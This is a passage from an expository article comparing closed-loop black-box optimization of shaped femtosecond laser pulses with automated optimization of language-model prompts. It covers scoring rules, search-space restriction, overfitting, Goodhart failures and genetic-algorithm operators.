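# Closed-loop black-box optimization of inputs, from shaped laser pulses to language-model prompts

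## How a closed loop steers a system without a model of it

Closed-loop black-box optimization searches for good inputs to a system whose behaviour nobody can calculate well enough in advance. The experimenter tries an input, measures the output, passes the measurement to an algorithm that proposes the next input, and repeats. The system is called a *black box* because the search uses only its inputs and measured outputs, even if people know more about it. Physicists and chemists have used this method with very short laser pulses since the late 1990s, under the name *adaptive feedback control*. In *wavefront shaping*, a related branch of optics, the same loop adjusts many segments of a light beam until the beam focuses through a material that scatters light. More recently, the method has spread to language models. *Prompt optimization* automatically searches for the instructions or examples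 that make a fixed model do a task best, and *automated red-teaming* searches for inputs that make a model behave badly, so that developers can fix the faults.

### One turn with a laser pulse

In the small molecule CH₂BrI, one carbon atom holds both a bromine and an iodine atom. An intense laser pulse lasting some tens of femtoseconds (1 femtosecond, or fs, is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) can ionize and break the molecule, leaving a charged fragment that may contain the bromine or the iodine. *Learning-based Quantum Robust Control* (2017) describes a search for pulses that favour the fragment containing bromine.

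A *pulse shaper* makes such a search possible. A very short pulse necessarily contains a range of colours. *Quantum Physics Under Control* (Walmsley and Rabitz, 2003) explains that a grating in the shaper spreads these colours out so that each narrow band lands at its own position. There, a row of liquid-crystal pixels shifts the phase of each band, which is how far its wave is through its cycle. Some shapers also dim individual bands. A second grating then recombines the colours. Phase shifts change how the pulse's energy is spread over time but not the total energy, so the output may be one sharp burst, a train of bursts or a sweep from red to blue. When every colour is in step, the output is a *transform-limited pulse*, the shortest and most intense pulse that the spectrum and energy allow. Experimenters use it as a reference because higher intensity alone speeds up many of the processes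 they study.

In each turn of the loop, a computer sends a setting to the shaper, and the shaped pulse hits the molecules. A mass spectrometer sorts the charged fragments by their flight time to a detector, and the computer divides one count by the other. That ratio is the *score*, which laser papers call the yield or fitness. The shaper setting is a *candidate*, and one evaluation of it is a *trial*. The algorithm uses the scores so far to propose new settings. It is often a genetic algorithm, which recombines and randomly alters the better candidates. The chamber then receives a new sample of the molecule, and the next turn begins. *Quantum Optimal Control Theory* (2007) includes this replacement step in its outline of the procedure. Pearson, White and colleagues, in *Coherent control using adaptive learning algorithms*, normally used 60 pulse shapes per round and filled the first round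 with random ones.

The loop is still used daily to re-compress pulses that have spread out in lenses and fibres. Wysowska, Chlebowski and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AlGaAs diodes provide simplified feedback for adaptive femtosecond pulse compression*, stretched pulses to about 600 fs and used a search over the settings of a 640-pixel shaper to shorten them again. In one version the score was the current from an ordinary light-emitting diode, which rises as the pulse gets shorter. The algorithm had no description of the stretching, yet four runs ended at a mean of 216.5 fs. The four final settings had similar overall profiles but differed in their details. Wysowska and colleagues also measured the pulse duration with a separate instrument to confirm that the pulses had shortened as the diode current rose, a check that is this easy in few closed-loop problems.

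### One turn with a prompt

A *language model* is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) describes this in terms of control theory, with the text so far as the state of the system and each new token as either a control input from outside or a sample from the model. The text from outside is the *prompt*. Developers often put the same instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of every conversation, so a small change to them can affect many conversations.

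*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to a question-answering system that searches a document collection twice. After the first search, a language model receives the question and a summary of the results, and writes the second query. The starting prompt was a single line telling it to produce a query from those two fields. Each round, the optimizer picks a prompt from a pool, runs the system on a small batch of questions and records the scores. A language model then receives the prompt, a transcript of the runs, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, and writes a revision. If the revision scores better on the same batch, the optimizer adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger set of questions. When the *budget*, the allowance of trials, runs out, the optimizer returns the prompt with the best average on that larger set. The model's weights, the numbers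 fixed in training, do not change. The final prompt contains several hundred words of advice, including an example in which the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

GEPA uses more information than a laser loop usually has, because its reviser works from whole transcripts. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) studied an optimizer that receives only one number per prompt, because a company testing system prompts on its users may learn only an overall satisfaction or return rate for each version. They allowed 30 prompts in total, in batches of five.

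A few lines of code can mark a reply when the question has a known answer. For essays, advice or conversation, developers often use a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) explain in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that developers use judge models because human evaluators are few and expensive, and they list known biases towards answers of certain lengths, answers in certain positions, and models similar to the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that high agreement between a judge's repeated verdicts often hides a severe position bias. Even so, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdict as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

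### The problem stated formally

Let *u* be a candidate, *U* the set of candidates the apparatus allows, and *s* the score that a single measurement of *u* returns. Because *s* varies from one measurement to the next, the quantity of interest is its expected value,

*J*(*u*) = E[*s* | *u*],

and the problem is to find a candidate *u\** in *U* that makes *J* as large as possible without exceeding the budget. *J* regarded as a function of all the input variables is the *control landscape*. Nobody observes *J*(*u*) itself. After *n* measurements the experimenter has an average,

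*Ĵ*(*u*) = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*,

and if the measurements are independent, its typical error is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many measurements.

For a prompt *p*, chance enters twice, through the choice of task and through the sampling of the reply:

*J*(*p*) = E over tasks *x* of E over replies *y* to (*x*, *p*) of *S*(*x*, *y*),

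where *S* is the scoring rule. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, write the same objective as an expected loss to minimize, for a model that they can reach only through a paid interface, with no access to its weights, internal activations or gradients. In practice they estimate it on a finite set of examples, like everyone else. The resulting error is easy to underrate. For a prompt that answers 70% of questions correctly, a sample of 100 questions gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If two prompts, each tried on its own hundred questions, come out three points apart, chance could easily account for it.

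When the number of model calls is limited, measuring each prompt more precisely also means testing fewer prompts. A single trial may take hundreds of calls, and some papers count calls instead of trials. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) considers a cap of 250 calls. That is enough for ten trials of 25 questions each, or five trials of 50.

### The 1992 proposal

Before closed-loop control, theorists tried to calculate the right pulse. They wrote down the molecule's Hamiltonian, the expression for its energy that determines how it evolves, and solved Schrödinger's equation, the equation of motion of quantum mechanics, for one light field after another. This works for simple systems. For larger molecules, the computation grows exponentially with the number of particles, and the outcome depends on interference among many quantum pathways, so a small error in the Hamiltonian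 can spoil the design. Even a correct design could still fail if the laser was imperfectly calibrated.

Brif, Chakrabarti and Rabitz (2009), in *Control of quantum phenomena*, trace the idea of controlling molecules without a model to a 1992 paper by Judson and Rabitz, *Teaching lasers to control molecules*. A real molecule in a laser field evolves exactly as Schrödinger's equation requires, in far less than a second. The laser, sample and detector therefore act as an analogue computer for that equation, with the pulse as the input and the measured outcome as the solution. An experimenter who only wants to know which pulse gives the best outcome doesn't need to write down the Hamiltonian.

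In the paper, Judson and Rabitz simulated the apparatus on a computer, and their algorithm learned pulse sequences that excite chosen rotational states of a two-atom molecule. They had to solve numerically the equation that experimenters could later skip, which was feasible because the molecule was so small. The result showed that a search guided only by measured fitness could succeed on such a system, but left open whether a laboratory laser would be steady enough. A further simulation, *Teaching lasers to control molecules in the presence of laboratory field uncertainty*, added noise in the laser field and imprecision in the yield measurements, using a four-state model and the hydrogen fluoride molecule as examples. Laboratory evidence followed in 1997, when Kent Wilson's group used the loop to increase a dye's fluorescence. In 1998 Gerber's group changed the ratio between two fragments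 of an iron compound from 5:1 to 1:1.

The argument for the loop depends on trials being fast. Walmsley and Rabitz wrote in 2003 that shaped-pulse experiments could run thousands or even millions of trials in minutes, but the rate depends heavily on the equipment. Wysowska and colleagues wait 200 milliseconds for the liquid crystals to settle and then average 200 readings. A batch of 11 candidates therefore takes about 6 seconds, and a thousand candidates would take about nine minutes. The loop also produces only a pulse and a score. Finding out why the pulse works takes further experiments and, usually, the modelling that the loop avoided.

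### Real-time feedback is a different thing

Engineers usually use "closed loop" to mean that a system is corrected while it runs, as when a thermostat reads a room's temperature and corrects it as the room warms up. Physicists call the quantum version *real-time feedback*. In adaptive feedback control, each trial runs to its end uncorrected, the measurement normally comes after the pulse has passed, and the next trial starts from a fresh sample in the same initial state. For this reason, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2014) leave adaptive feedback out of their review, *Quantum feedback*. They class it as a method for obtaining a control protocol and reserve "feedback control" for acting on a system as information about it arrives. The winning pulse stays fixed once the search is over.

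Measuring a quantum system disturbs it. A real-time controller has to allow for that disturbance and for the delay in its own electronics, which may be longer than the process it is meant to correct. A search loop avoids both problems by testing each input on a fresh sample. But it can't correct a random error in a single run, and can only favour inputs that do well on average across such errors. Brif and colleagues consider this an advantage, because pulses that work only under perfect conditions score badly and the search discards them.

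Starting fresh is easy with a language model, because each trial opens a new conversation with the same weights. Language models can also be corrected in real time. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes external controllers that monitor a model's outputs and send corrective signals, much as in a physical control system.

### How the two fields line up

| Part of the loop | Laser pulses | Prompts |
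|---|---|---|
| Input | Phase, and sometimes amplitude, of each colour | Wording of instructions, choice of examples |
| System | Fresh sample of molecules, or a crystal or diode | Fixed language model, new conversation each time |
| Score | Fragment ratio, fluorescence, photocurrent | Share of correct answers, judge model's rating, user behaviour |
| Noise | Laser fluctuations, detector noise | Random sampling of replies, limited sample of tasks |
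| Budget | 60 candidates per round (Pearson and colleagues); 11 in about 6 seconds (Wysowska and colleagues) | 30 candidates in total (Lin and colleagues) |

The same mathematics can serve both fields, but phase varies continuously, while text is discrete. Hardware may divide phase into steps. The shaper of Pearson and colleagues, for example, has 100 colours with 8-bit control of phase and amplitude, which gives 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible pulses. Neighbouring settings are still physically similar, though, and the algorithm can average two pulses or smooth one. There is no equivalent way to average two sentences. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that prompts with similar meanings tend to perform similarly, so a search can use one prompt's score to estimate how similar prompts will perform. They also cite evidence that changing only the formatting can shift accuracy a great deal.

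The other difference is that the laws governing the laser experiment are known, even where nobody can solve the equations, while no comparable theory predicts which prompt should score best. In easy cases, theory can check the loop's result. When Pearson and colleagues maximized the frequency-doubled light from a crystal, simulation and experiment arrived at the same pulse apart from a slight sweep in colour, within the resolution of their measurement. The scores also come from different sources, since a prompt's score is often assigned by another model rather than measured physically, as an ion count is.

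### What can go wrong

Suppose the search returns a candidate *û* whose measured score is well above that of the starting point *u*₀. Let *G*(*u*) stand for the *goal*, which is what the experimenter wants and what the score is meant to represent. The search can still have failed in several ways despite the higher score.

The search may have left *J*(*û*) well below *J*(*u\**) because the budget ran out or because it settled in a *trap*, a local maximum of the landscape below the best attainable score. Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA to avoid traps by keeping prompts that are best on at least one question, even if their average is lower. In quantum control, theorists have argued that under certain assumptions the landscape contains no traps.

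*Overfitting* is a gain on the trials or examples used in the search that does not carry over to new ones. In the notation above, *Ĵ*(*û*) exceeds *J*(*û*). Selecting the candidate with the best score is enough to cause it. If twenty candidates were equally good, measurement noise would still make one score highest, and that score would overstate how good it was. Zhu and colleagues tuned the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, through eight rounds of comparison on live users. The winners' measured gains, multiplied together, gave a 29.4% relative improvement in the share of users who came back the next day. The estimate fell to 13.2% after a statistical correction for using the same measurements to pick the winners and calculate their gains.

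A *Goodhart failure*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is optimization that raises the score but leaves the goal no better or worse off, so that *J*(*û*) is greater than *J*(*u*₀) while *G*(*û*) is no greater than *G*(*u*₀). Fresh trials can expose overfitting but not a Goodhart failure, because they only measure *J* again. For the chatbot Ash, Zhu and colleagues optimized next-day return instead of a clinical measure of symptoms, because the software logs returns automatically, while symptom questionnaires burden users and some stop answering. They defend the choice with evidence that more engaged users also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire, and before promoting a prompt they exclude any that does worse on tests for safety and flattery. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a starting point, but it does not settle whether a prompt selected for bringing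 people back also makes them better, since an association found among users in general may not hold for the extra visits that the optimization produced.

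## Choosing the score and the parts of the input to vary

Before the first trial, the experimenter has to choose a scoring rule, which turns a mass spectrum or a batch of replies into the number *s*, and the set *U* of allowed candidates. *U* depends on which parts of the input the algorithm may change, and in what steps. The search can't correct a poor choice of either, because it maximizes whatever number it receives and never returns a candidate from outside *U*.

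### Yields, ratios and reference signals

The simplest laser score is an absolute yield, such as the brightness of a dye or the count of one ion. Any pulse that makes more of the product scores higher, however it does so. According to Brif and colleagues, Wilson's group used two scores in the 1997 dye experiment. One was the total number of excited molecules, and the other was that number divided by the energy of the laser light. The two can rank pulses differently, because a dim pulse may excite few molecules in total but many per unit of energy.

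Neither version is much use to a chemist who wants one product instead of another, since a pulse that doubles every product also doubles the wanted one. Dividing the yield of one product by that of another cancels such common factors. In 1998 Gerber's group used such a ratio to control how the molecule CpFe(CO)₂Cl breaks up. Its iron atom holds a chlorine atom, two carbon monoxide groups and a ring of five carbon atoms, written Cp. A laser pulse may remove one carbon monoxide, leaving the ion CpFe(CO)Cl⁺, or remove the ring and both carbon monoxides, leaving FeCl⁺. The group crossed a beam of these molecules with shaped pulses, counted the two ions in a mass spectrometer, and gave the ratio of the larger ion to the smaller to an evolutionary algorithm, a close relative of the genetic algorithm. Without a model of the molecule, the algorithm reached a ratio of 5:1 when maximizing and 1:1 when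 minimizing. The control was only partial, because even the best pulse for FeCl⁺ produced no more of it than of the larger ion.

A ratio carries no information about quantity. Five thousand ions against one thousand score the same as five against one, although the second result is almost worthless as evidence. If the ions arrive independently, the relative error of a ratio of counts *A* and *B* is roughly

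√(1/*A* + 1/*B*),

which is 11% for counts of 500 and 100 but 110% for counts of 5 and 1. A search that maximizes a ratio is therefore drawn towards pulses that produce very few ions, because their scores scatter most and the luckiest of them come out on top. Requiring a minimum count, or averaging over many laser shots, limits the damage. Pastirk, Kangas and Dantus (2005), in *Multidimensional Analytical Method Based on Binary Phase Shaping of Femtosecond Pulses*, typically recorded fewer than 1,000 ions per shot and averaged 128 shots for each spectrum.

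Another option is to divide one ion's signal by the total ion signal, as Lozovoy, Gunaratne and colleagues (2006) did in *Control of Molecular Fragmentation Using Binary Phase-Shaped Femtosecond Laser Pulses*. This share can't exceed one, so it doesn't shoot up when one competing product vanishes. It also groups all the competing products together, which is a drawback if only one of them matters.

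A ratio can also serve as the score when the goal is to excite one substance in a mixture but not another. In 2001 Gerber's group dissolved two dyes in methanol, the laser dye DCM and a ruthenium compound, and looked for a pulse that would excite only DCM. The score was the light emitted by DCM divided by the light emitted by the ruthenium compound. Brif and colleagues report that this ratio hardly changed when the group varied the wavelength, the intensity or the linear chirp (a steady sweep in colour from the start of the pulse to its end) one at a time. A free search over pulse shapes then improved it by about 50%.

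The flat scans show only that no single one of those adjustments can distinguish the two dyes; changing several together might still do so. The made-up score *s* = 1 + *ab*/2 behaves the same way. Starting from *a* = *b* = 0, changing either variable alone leaves the score at 1, while setting both to 1 raises it to 1.5.

The denominator can also be a reference signal from outside the system. A common choice is the frequency-doubled light, or second harmonic, that the same pulse produces in a crystal. Dividing by it is meant to discount effects that come merely from the pulse being short and intense, but it does this exactly only in special cases. For a simple pulse of fixed energy and duration τ, a process that absorbs *n* photons at once gives a signal roughly proportional to 1/τⁿ⁻¹. The second harmonic behaves like the case *n* = 2, so the quotient goes as 1/τⁿ⁻². The duration therefore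 cancels when the process absorbs two photons, but the score is still higher for shorter pulses when it absorbs three, and higher for longer pulses when it absorbs one.

*Problem complexity in femtosecond quantum control* (Brixner, 2001) describes measuring the second harmonic alongside the score for CpFe(CO)₂Cl. The yield of directly ionized molecules followed the second harmonic one to one, but the fragment ratio showed no clear correlation with it. Pulse intensity, often a misleading explanation of success, therefore can't by itself account for the change in the ratio.

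### Scores for prompts

For a task with short, fixed answers, a prompt's usual score is exact-match accuracy, the fraction of the model's answers that are identical to the reference answers. Davari and colleagues use it on five reasoning tasks. Because only the final answer is scored, a lucky guess counts as much as sound reasoning, and a correct answer in an unexpected format counts as an error. A prompt can therefore score much higher just by telling the model how to format its answer, which is useful if another program has to read the reply but not if a person does. Accuracy is also coarse. A batch of ten questions allows only eleven different scores, so many candidates will tie.

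When the model's task is to write software, the developer can run each program on prepared inputs and count how many outputs are right. Unlike a comparison with one reference program, these tests accept any program that behaves correctly. They don't cover inputs that nobody thought to test, and they usually don't measure readability or security. The developer still has to decide how to score a program that passes nine tests out of ten. A score of 0 is appropriate if the goal is a working program, but a score of 0.9 gives the search more information because it distinguishes a nearly correct program from one that fails most tests.

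For essays and advice, a judge model can score replies against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric can cover tone, completeness or tact, but it misses any quality its writers didn't list, and the judge adds its own biases. A judge that gives nearly every reply four points out of five also helps little in choosing between good prompts, even if each score is defensible. Automated red-teaming often relies on judges too, to score how harmful outputs are.

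A score doesn't show why a prompt failed. Some optimizers therefore add written feedback from a language model, which reads the failed replies and describes the prompt's faults, such as a missing constraint or an ambiguous instruction. Davari and colleagues point out that feedback from failures alone omits what the prompt already does well, so an edit that fixes one error may delete an instruction that many correct answers depend on. Their method also has a model read the successes and list the parts of the prompt to keep. They tested it on two older OpenAI models. On a task about geometric shapes, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 32.7% with the default prompt, 52.1% after optimization with feedback from failures alone, and 61.6% when the optimizer also used the notes on successes.

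One-sided feedback was most clearly harmful when the starting prompt was already good. Davari and colleagues took a prompt tuned for GPT-3.5-turbo on a task about a table of penguins and moved it to GPT-4o, where it scored 95.8%. Fifteen rounds of failure-driven revision lowered the score to 92.3%, averaged over five runs, while the full method raised it to 98.0%.

That method also addresses the variation in written feedback from one request to the next. Each critique is a model's guess about the cause of an error, so Davari and colleagues collect several and have a model merge them. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the benefit increased with the number of critiques up to about six, then shrank because summaries of more critiques tended to become generic. Written feedback also can't rank two prompts, so optimizers that use it still need a numerical score to decide which revision to keep.

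### Several scores at once

Often the goal has parts that conflict. In fluorescence microscopy, a more intense pulse makes a protein glow more brightly but also destroys it sooner, an effect called photobleaching. Brif and colleagues describe a closed-loop experiment on green fluorescent protein that cut bleaching to a quarter without dimming the fluorescence. A prompt developer may likewise want answers that are accurate, short and cheap to produce.

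One candidate *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the *Pareto front*, and any candidate off the front is a poor choice. Moving along the front improves one score but worsens another, and measurements alone aren't enough to decide which trade-off to accept.

Many experimenters avoid the question by adding the scores together with weights. Suppose three prompts have these scores for accuracy and brevity:

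| Prompt | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three candidates are on the front. With weight *w* on accuracy and 1 − *w* on brevity, A scores 0.1 + 0.8*w*, B scores 0.9 − 0.8*w*, and C always scores 0.4. For any weight, A or B scores at least 0.5, so C is never selected, even though it may be the only one of the three that people would want to use. On a graph of the two scores, candidates with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum moves this line outward to the last candidate it touches, which is never on a part of the front that curves inward.

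Maximizing the ratio of two product yields, *A*/*B*, is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of their logarithms, because log(*A*/*B*) = log *A* − log *B*. Doubling the wanted fragment and halving the unwanted one therefore count as equally good, even if the chemist values one more than the other. Other formulas can weight the two changes very unequally. Guerrero, Arango and Reyes (2018), in *Experimentally Attainable Optimal Pulse Shapes Obtained with the Aid of Genetic Algorithms*, simulated a two-atom molecule that can break apart through two channels. To favour channel 2 over channel 3, they maximized *J*₂ + 1/*J*₃, where *J*₂ and *J*₃ are the probability flows through the channels. If the flows were 0.3 and 0.02, doubling the wanted one would add 0.3 to the score and halving the unwanted one would add 50. A search with such a score would mostly suppress channel 3. Guerrero and colleagues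 compared their final pulses by the ratio *J*₂/*J*₃, which is not the quantity they had optimized.

The experimenter can reach candidates like prompt C by setting a floor for one score and maximizing the other, as Zhu and colleagues did for the chatbot Ash when they excluded prompts that did worse on safety tests. Maximizing the lower of the two scores also selects C. The experimenter can also keep the whole front and choose at the end. Brif and colleagues describe a search of this kind on the molecule NaK, with the ionization yield as one objective and the removal of unnecessary colours from the pulse as the other. The resulting curve showed how much the yield fell as the pulse was simplified. GEPA similarly keeps any prompt that is best on at least one question, treating every question as a separate score.

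Fronts become unwieldy as the number of scores grows. Among 100 candidates whose scores are unrelated to one another, about 5 will be on the front with two scores and about 14 with three. With dozens of scores, almost every candidate will be on the front. Measurement noise also adds candidates, since one lucky reading can put a mediocre candidate on the front.

### Free pixels, smooth curves and on/off patterns

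A pulse shaper with 128 pixels may let the algorithm set every pixel independently. *Adaptive control of CO₂ bending vibration* (2008) puts the number of possible settings for phase alone, with 700 steps per pixel, at 700¹²⁸, or about 1.5 × 10³⁶⁴. Pastirk and colleagues assumed 100 steps per pixel, which still gives 10²⁵⁶ settings, and estimated that their apparatus could run fewer than 10⁸ tests a day. A search over free pixels can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the settings, and it succeeds only if the scores it measures along the way guide it towards better settings.

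Smooth curves cut the number of variables by giving up independent pixels. *Adaptive control of CO2 bending vibration* describes a search that expressed the phase φ at each frequency ω as a Taylor series around the central frequency ω₀:

φ(ω) = φ₀ + φ₁(ω − ω₀) + φ₂(ω − ω₀)²/2 + φ₃(ω − ω₀)³/6 + …

The algorithm then adjusts the coefficients. The first two hardly affect the pulse's shape, because φ₀ leaves its outline unchanged and φ₁ only delays it. The coefficient φ₂ produces linear chirp, and φ₃ makes the pulse lopsided. Four useful coefficients with 100 values each give 10⁸ combinations, so an otherwise impossible experiment would take roughly a day at the fastest rate that Pastirk and colleagues considered. Each coefficient also has a physical meaning, which helps the experimenter understand how the winning pulse works. But choosing the curve reintroduces some of the theory that the closed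 loop was meant to avoid. *Quantum Optimal Control Theory* calls calculations that respect the experimental constraints "extremely important" for finding a good curve.

On/off patterns keep the pixels and restrict their values. Pastirk and colleagues allowed only two phases, 0 and π, so that any two colours are shifted either equally or by exactly half a cycle relative to each other. They chose this restriction because they expected control to depend on the relative phase between pairs of colours. For 128 pixels, it leaves

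2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ patterns.

At 10⁸ tests a day, trying every pattern would take about 10²⁸ years. Pastirk and colleagues therefore used only the 100 central pixels and tied them together in ten groups of ten, which left 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Only 512 of these are distinct, because shifting the phase of every colour by π doesn't change the result. The apparatus could try them all in minutes, without a search algorithm.

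The purpose was to identify chemicals by how they break up under different pulses. A good pair of patterns is enough for this, so there is no need to find the best possible pulse. For dimethyl phosphite, a stand-in for nerve agents, the ratio between two fragments was 1.93 with one pattern, 0.79 with another, and about 1 with a transform-limited pulse.

Trying every pattern also removes any doubt about whether the search stopped too soon. Lozovoy and colleagues used eight groups of pixels, which gives 256 patterns, and tested the whole set ten times to measure the scatter. At 256 laser shots per spectrum and 1,000 shots a second, the ten passes take about eleven minutes of laser time, plus pauses to reset the shaper. Such a survey finds the best pattern in the set, up to noise, but doesn't show whether a pulse outside the set would do better. Brif and colleagues raise this objection to another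 survey from Dantus's laboratory, arguing that even a very large set of preset pulses isn't guaranteed to include the best one. They are right, although a search through 10²⁵⁶ settings isn't guaranteed to find the best one either.

### Words, slots and examples

Text offers a similar range of choices. At one extreme, the algorithm can choose every token freely. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. Gradients can help find promising token changes, but computing them requires access to the model's internals, which a black-box search lacks. The search may also end in a string that works for no apparent reason, much like a jagged pulse found by varying every pixel freely.

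Most of the prompt optimizers described so far vary whole instructions, which a language model writes or revises. This confines the search to readable text without anyone having to define "readable". It is similar to restricting a laser pulse's phase to a smooth curve, except that nobody can list the instructions that remain allowed. The search can reach only what the language model is likely to write, so in practice it excludes useful but odd instructions that the model is very unlikely to produce.

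A template with slots is the closest prompt equivalent to grouped pixels. A developer might fix most of the prompt and leave four slots open, for the model's role, the method, the output format and the length, with five options for each. That makes 5⁴ = 625 prompts. Because every option appears in many combinations, the developer can estimate what each contributes and see whether two of them work well only together. Testing every prompt on 100 questions would require 62,500 model calls, so a set that is small by laser standards may still be too large to try in full.

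The search can instead keep the instructions fixed and vary which worked examples the model is shown. There are about 75 million ways to choose five examples from a pool of 100, or 9 billion if their order matters. Examples can convey a style or format that is hard to describe, but they are poor at conveying a rule that none of the examples in the pool illustrates.

### What a smaller search costs

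A search over fewer variables usually needs fewer trials and gives a result that is easier to understand, but it may exclude the best input. *Control of chirped pulse trains* notes that, for lasers, a restricted search is faster and ends in simpler pulses but risks revealing physics that is "too crude". Brif and colleagues describe a set of experiments on the molecule NaK in which researchers wrote the phase as a short Fourier series, a sum of a few waves, and removed terms step by step until the mechanism behind the best pulse became clear. In another NaK experiment, a free search over phase, amplitude and polarization (the direction in which the light's electric field oscillates) produced more ions than a search restricted to trains of two pulses.

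An experimenter may leave out a variable without realizing that it could be varied. Most pulse shapers, for example, keep polarization fixed. For the molecule K₂, pulses with shaped polarization gave a higher ion yield than the best pulses without it, because different routes to ionization respond to different directions of the field. A search over phase alone could not have found these pulses. Leaving out variables can also create apparent traps, which disappear when those variables are allowed to vary.

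The loss from restricting the search varies from case to case. Guerrero and colleagues built their simulated pulses from 30, 40 or 60 simple chirped pulses with five parameters each, and the ratio between the channels was 10.9, 11.4 and 12.3 respectively. Doubling the number of variables from 150 to 300 therefore raised the ratio by 13%. Montgomery, Meglen and Damrauer (2007), in *Robust Basis Functions for Control from Dimension Reduction of Adaptive Pulse-Shaping Experiments*, analysed 11,700 pulses from a search with 208 parameters and found that seven basic shapes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the score. This suggests that a far smaller search would have done nearly as well, but they needed the results of the large search to identify the seven shapes. The variation among thousands of mostly ordinary pulses may also have little to do with what separates the best pulse from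 the next best.

The form of the variables matters as well as their number. *Robust orthogonal parameterization of evolution strategy for adaptive laser pulse shaping* describes the phase by orthogonal functions, so that adjusting one doesn't largely repeat or undo the effect of adjusting another. Jafarpour, Savolainen and colleagues report that with this approach the search converged four times as fast and the final yield was 10% higher.

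An experimenter who can't tell in advance how much detail is needed can try several levels. *Multi-Level Evolution Strategies for High-Resolution Black-Box Control* (2020) describes a 640-pixel shaper whose neighbouring pixels share a setting in groups of 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2, which leaves between 20 and 320 variables. The test was to maximize two-photon absorption. In the laboratory, the best phase must cancel distortions from the laser itself. A search over only the two parameters needed to describe the theoretical optimum, a flat or straight-line phase, would have excluded it. Every coarse pattern is also a valid fine pattern, so the result from one level can be the starting point for the next. Similarly, a language model can take the best prompt found with a template and revise it without the template's limits.

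## Search procedures, from genetic algorithms to rewriting by a language model

After fixing the score and the allowed candidates, the experimenter still needs a rule for turning past scores into new candidates. Brif and colleagues report that search rules with a random element have worked especially well in laser experiments, and the genetic algorithm is the best known of them. Some early prompt optimizers also used it. Later ones replaced its random changes with revisions by a language model that is given information about what went wrong.

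### One generation on shaped pulses

Pearson and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because it works without slope information, tolerates noise and can escape a local maximum. They wrote each pulse as a string of numbers, its *genes*. Between 20 and 60 genes set the phase at chosen colours, and they interpolated linearly between those colours. In some experiments, another 10 to 20 genes set amplitudes. The set of pulses under test, the *population*, normally had 60 members.

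At the start of each generation, the shaper sends each pulse into the sample and the detector returns a score for it. The laser fired ten times a second, so measuring 60 pulses took at least six seconds.

The algorithm then draws parents by *roulette-wheel selection*, in which a pulse's chance of reproducing is proportional to its score. On raw scores this works badly late in a run, when all the pulses are similar. If the best scores 10 and the average is 9, the wheel favours the best by only 11%. Pearson and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores before each draw:

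scaled score = 2 − (best − score) / (best − average),

with negative values set to zero. The best pulse now gets 2 and an average one gets 1, however close they are. In the example, a pulse that scores 8 or less gets zero and leaves no offspring.

Parents produce new pulses by crossover and mutation. *Two-point crossover* cuts both strings at the same two random places and swaps the middle pieces. With cuts after the second and fourth genes, the parents *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄*a*₅*a*₆ and *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃*b*₄*b*₅*b*₆ give *a*₁*a*₂*b*₃*b*₄*a*₅*a*₆ and *b*₁*b*₂*a*₃*a*₄*b*₅*b*₆. This can combine good pieces from two pulses, but every gene value still comes from one of the parents. *Mutation* introduces new values by randomly changing some genes of a single parent.

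A few of the best pulses also pass unchanged into the next generation, a rule known as *elitism*. This guarantees that the best score never falls, unless the measurements are noisy, in which case a pulse may have been kept because of one lucky reading. The cycle repeats until the experimenters stop it. A hundred generations of 60 pulses would take 6,000 trials and at least ten minutes of laser time.

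### Operators that compete

Crossover and mutation are *operators*, rules for making new strings from old ones. Pearson and colleagues used seven, and their algorithm adjusted how often it applied each one during the run. The first two were two-point crossover and mutation. A third nudges genes slightly, and a fourth averages two parents. The other three draw on the physics of pulses. One smooths the phase by averaging it over neighbouring colours, one replaces a stretch of the phase with a simple curve, and one performs crossover on the pulse as a function of time instead of colour.

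Each operator has a weight, which is its chance of being the next one applied. It earns credit when it produces a pulse better than the best of the previous generation, or an ancestor of such a pulse. Ancestors count because a mutation may be useless until a later crossover combines it with the right partner. After the third generation, the weights change by the rule

new weight = 0.85 × old weight + 0.15 × share of recent credit,

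where "recent" means the last three generations. An operator with a weight of 0.10 that earns half the credit rises to 0.16, then to 0.21 if it keeps that share. No weight may fall below 5%, because some operators that do poorly early on become useful later. Averaging two parents was one of these.

The weights also carry some information about the physics. When the group steered how sodium molecules ionize, crossover in time gained weight and the operators that work on colours lost it, which suggests that the order of events within the pulse mattered. The search reached 88% when maximizing ionization without breakup and 73% when maximizing ionization with breakup. In another experiment, the group tried to minimize frequency-doubled light. They expected a plain sweep in colour, which spreads the pulse out in time, to work best, but the algorithm found a more complicated phase that did better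 than the strongest sweep their shaper could produce.

### Climbing a measured slope

A genetic algorithm compares candidates without estimating which direction is uphill. Gradient ascent does estimate it. The gradient ∇*J* is the list of slopes of the landscape, one for each of the *p* input variables, and each step moves the candidate along it:

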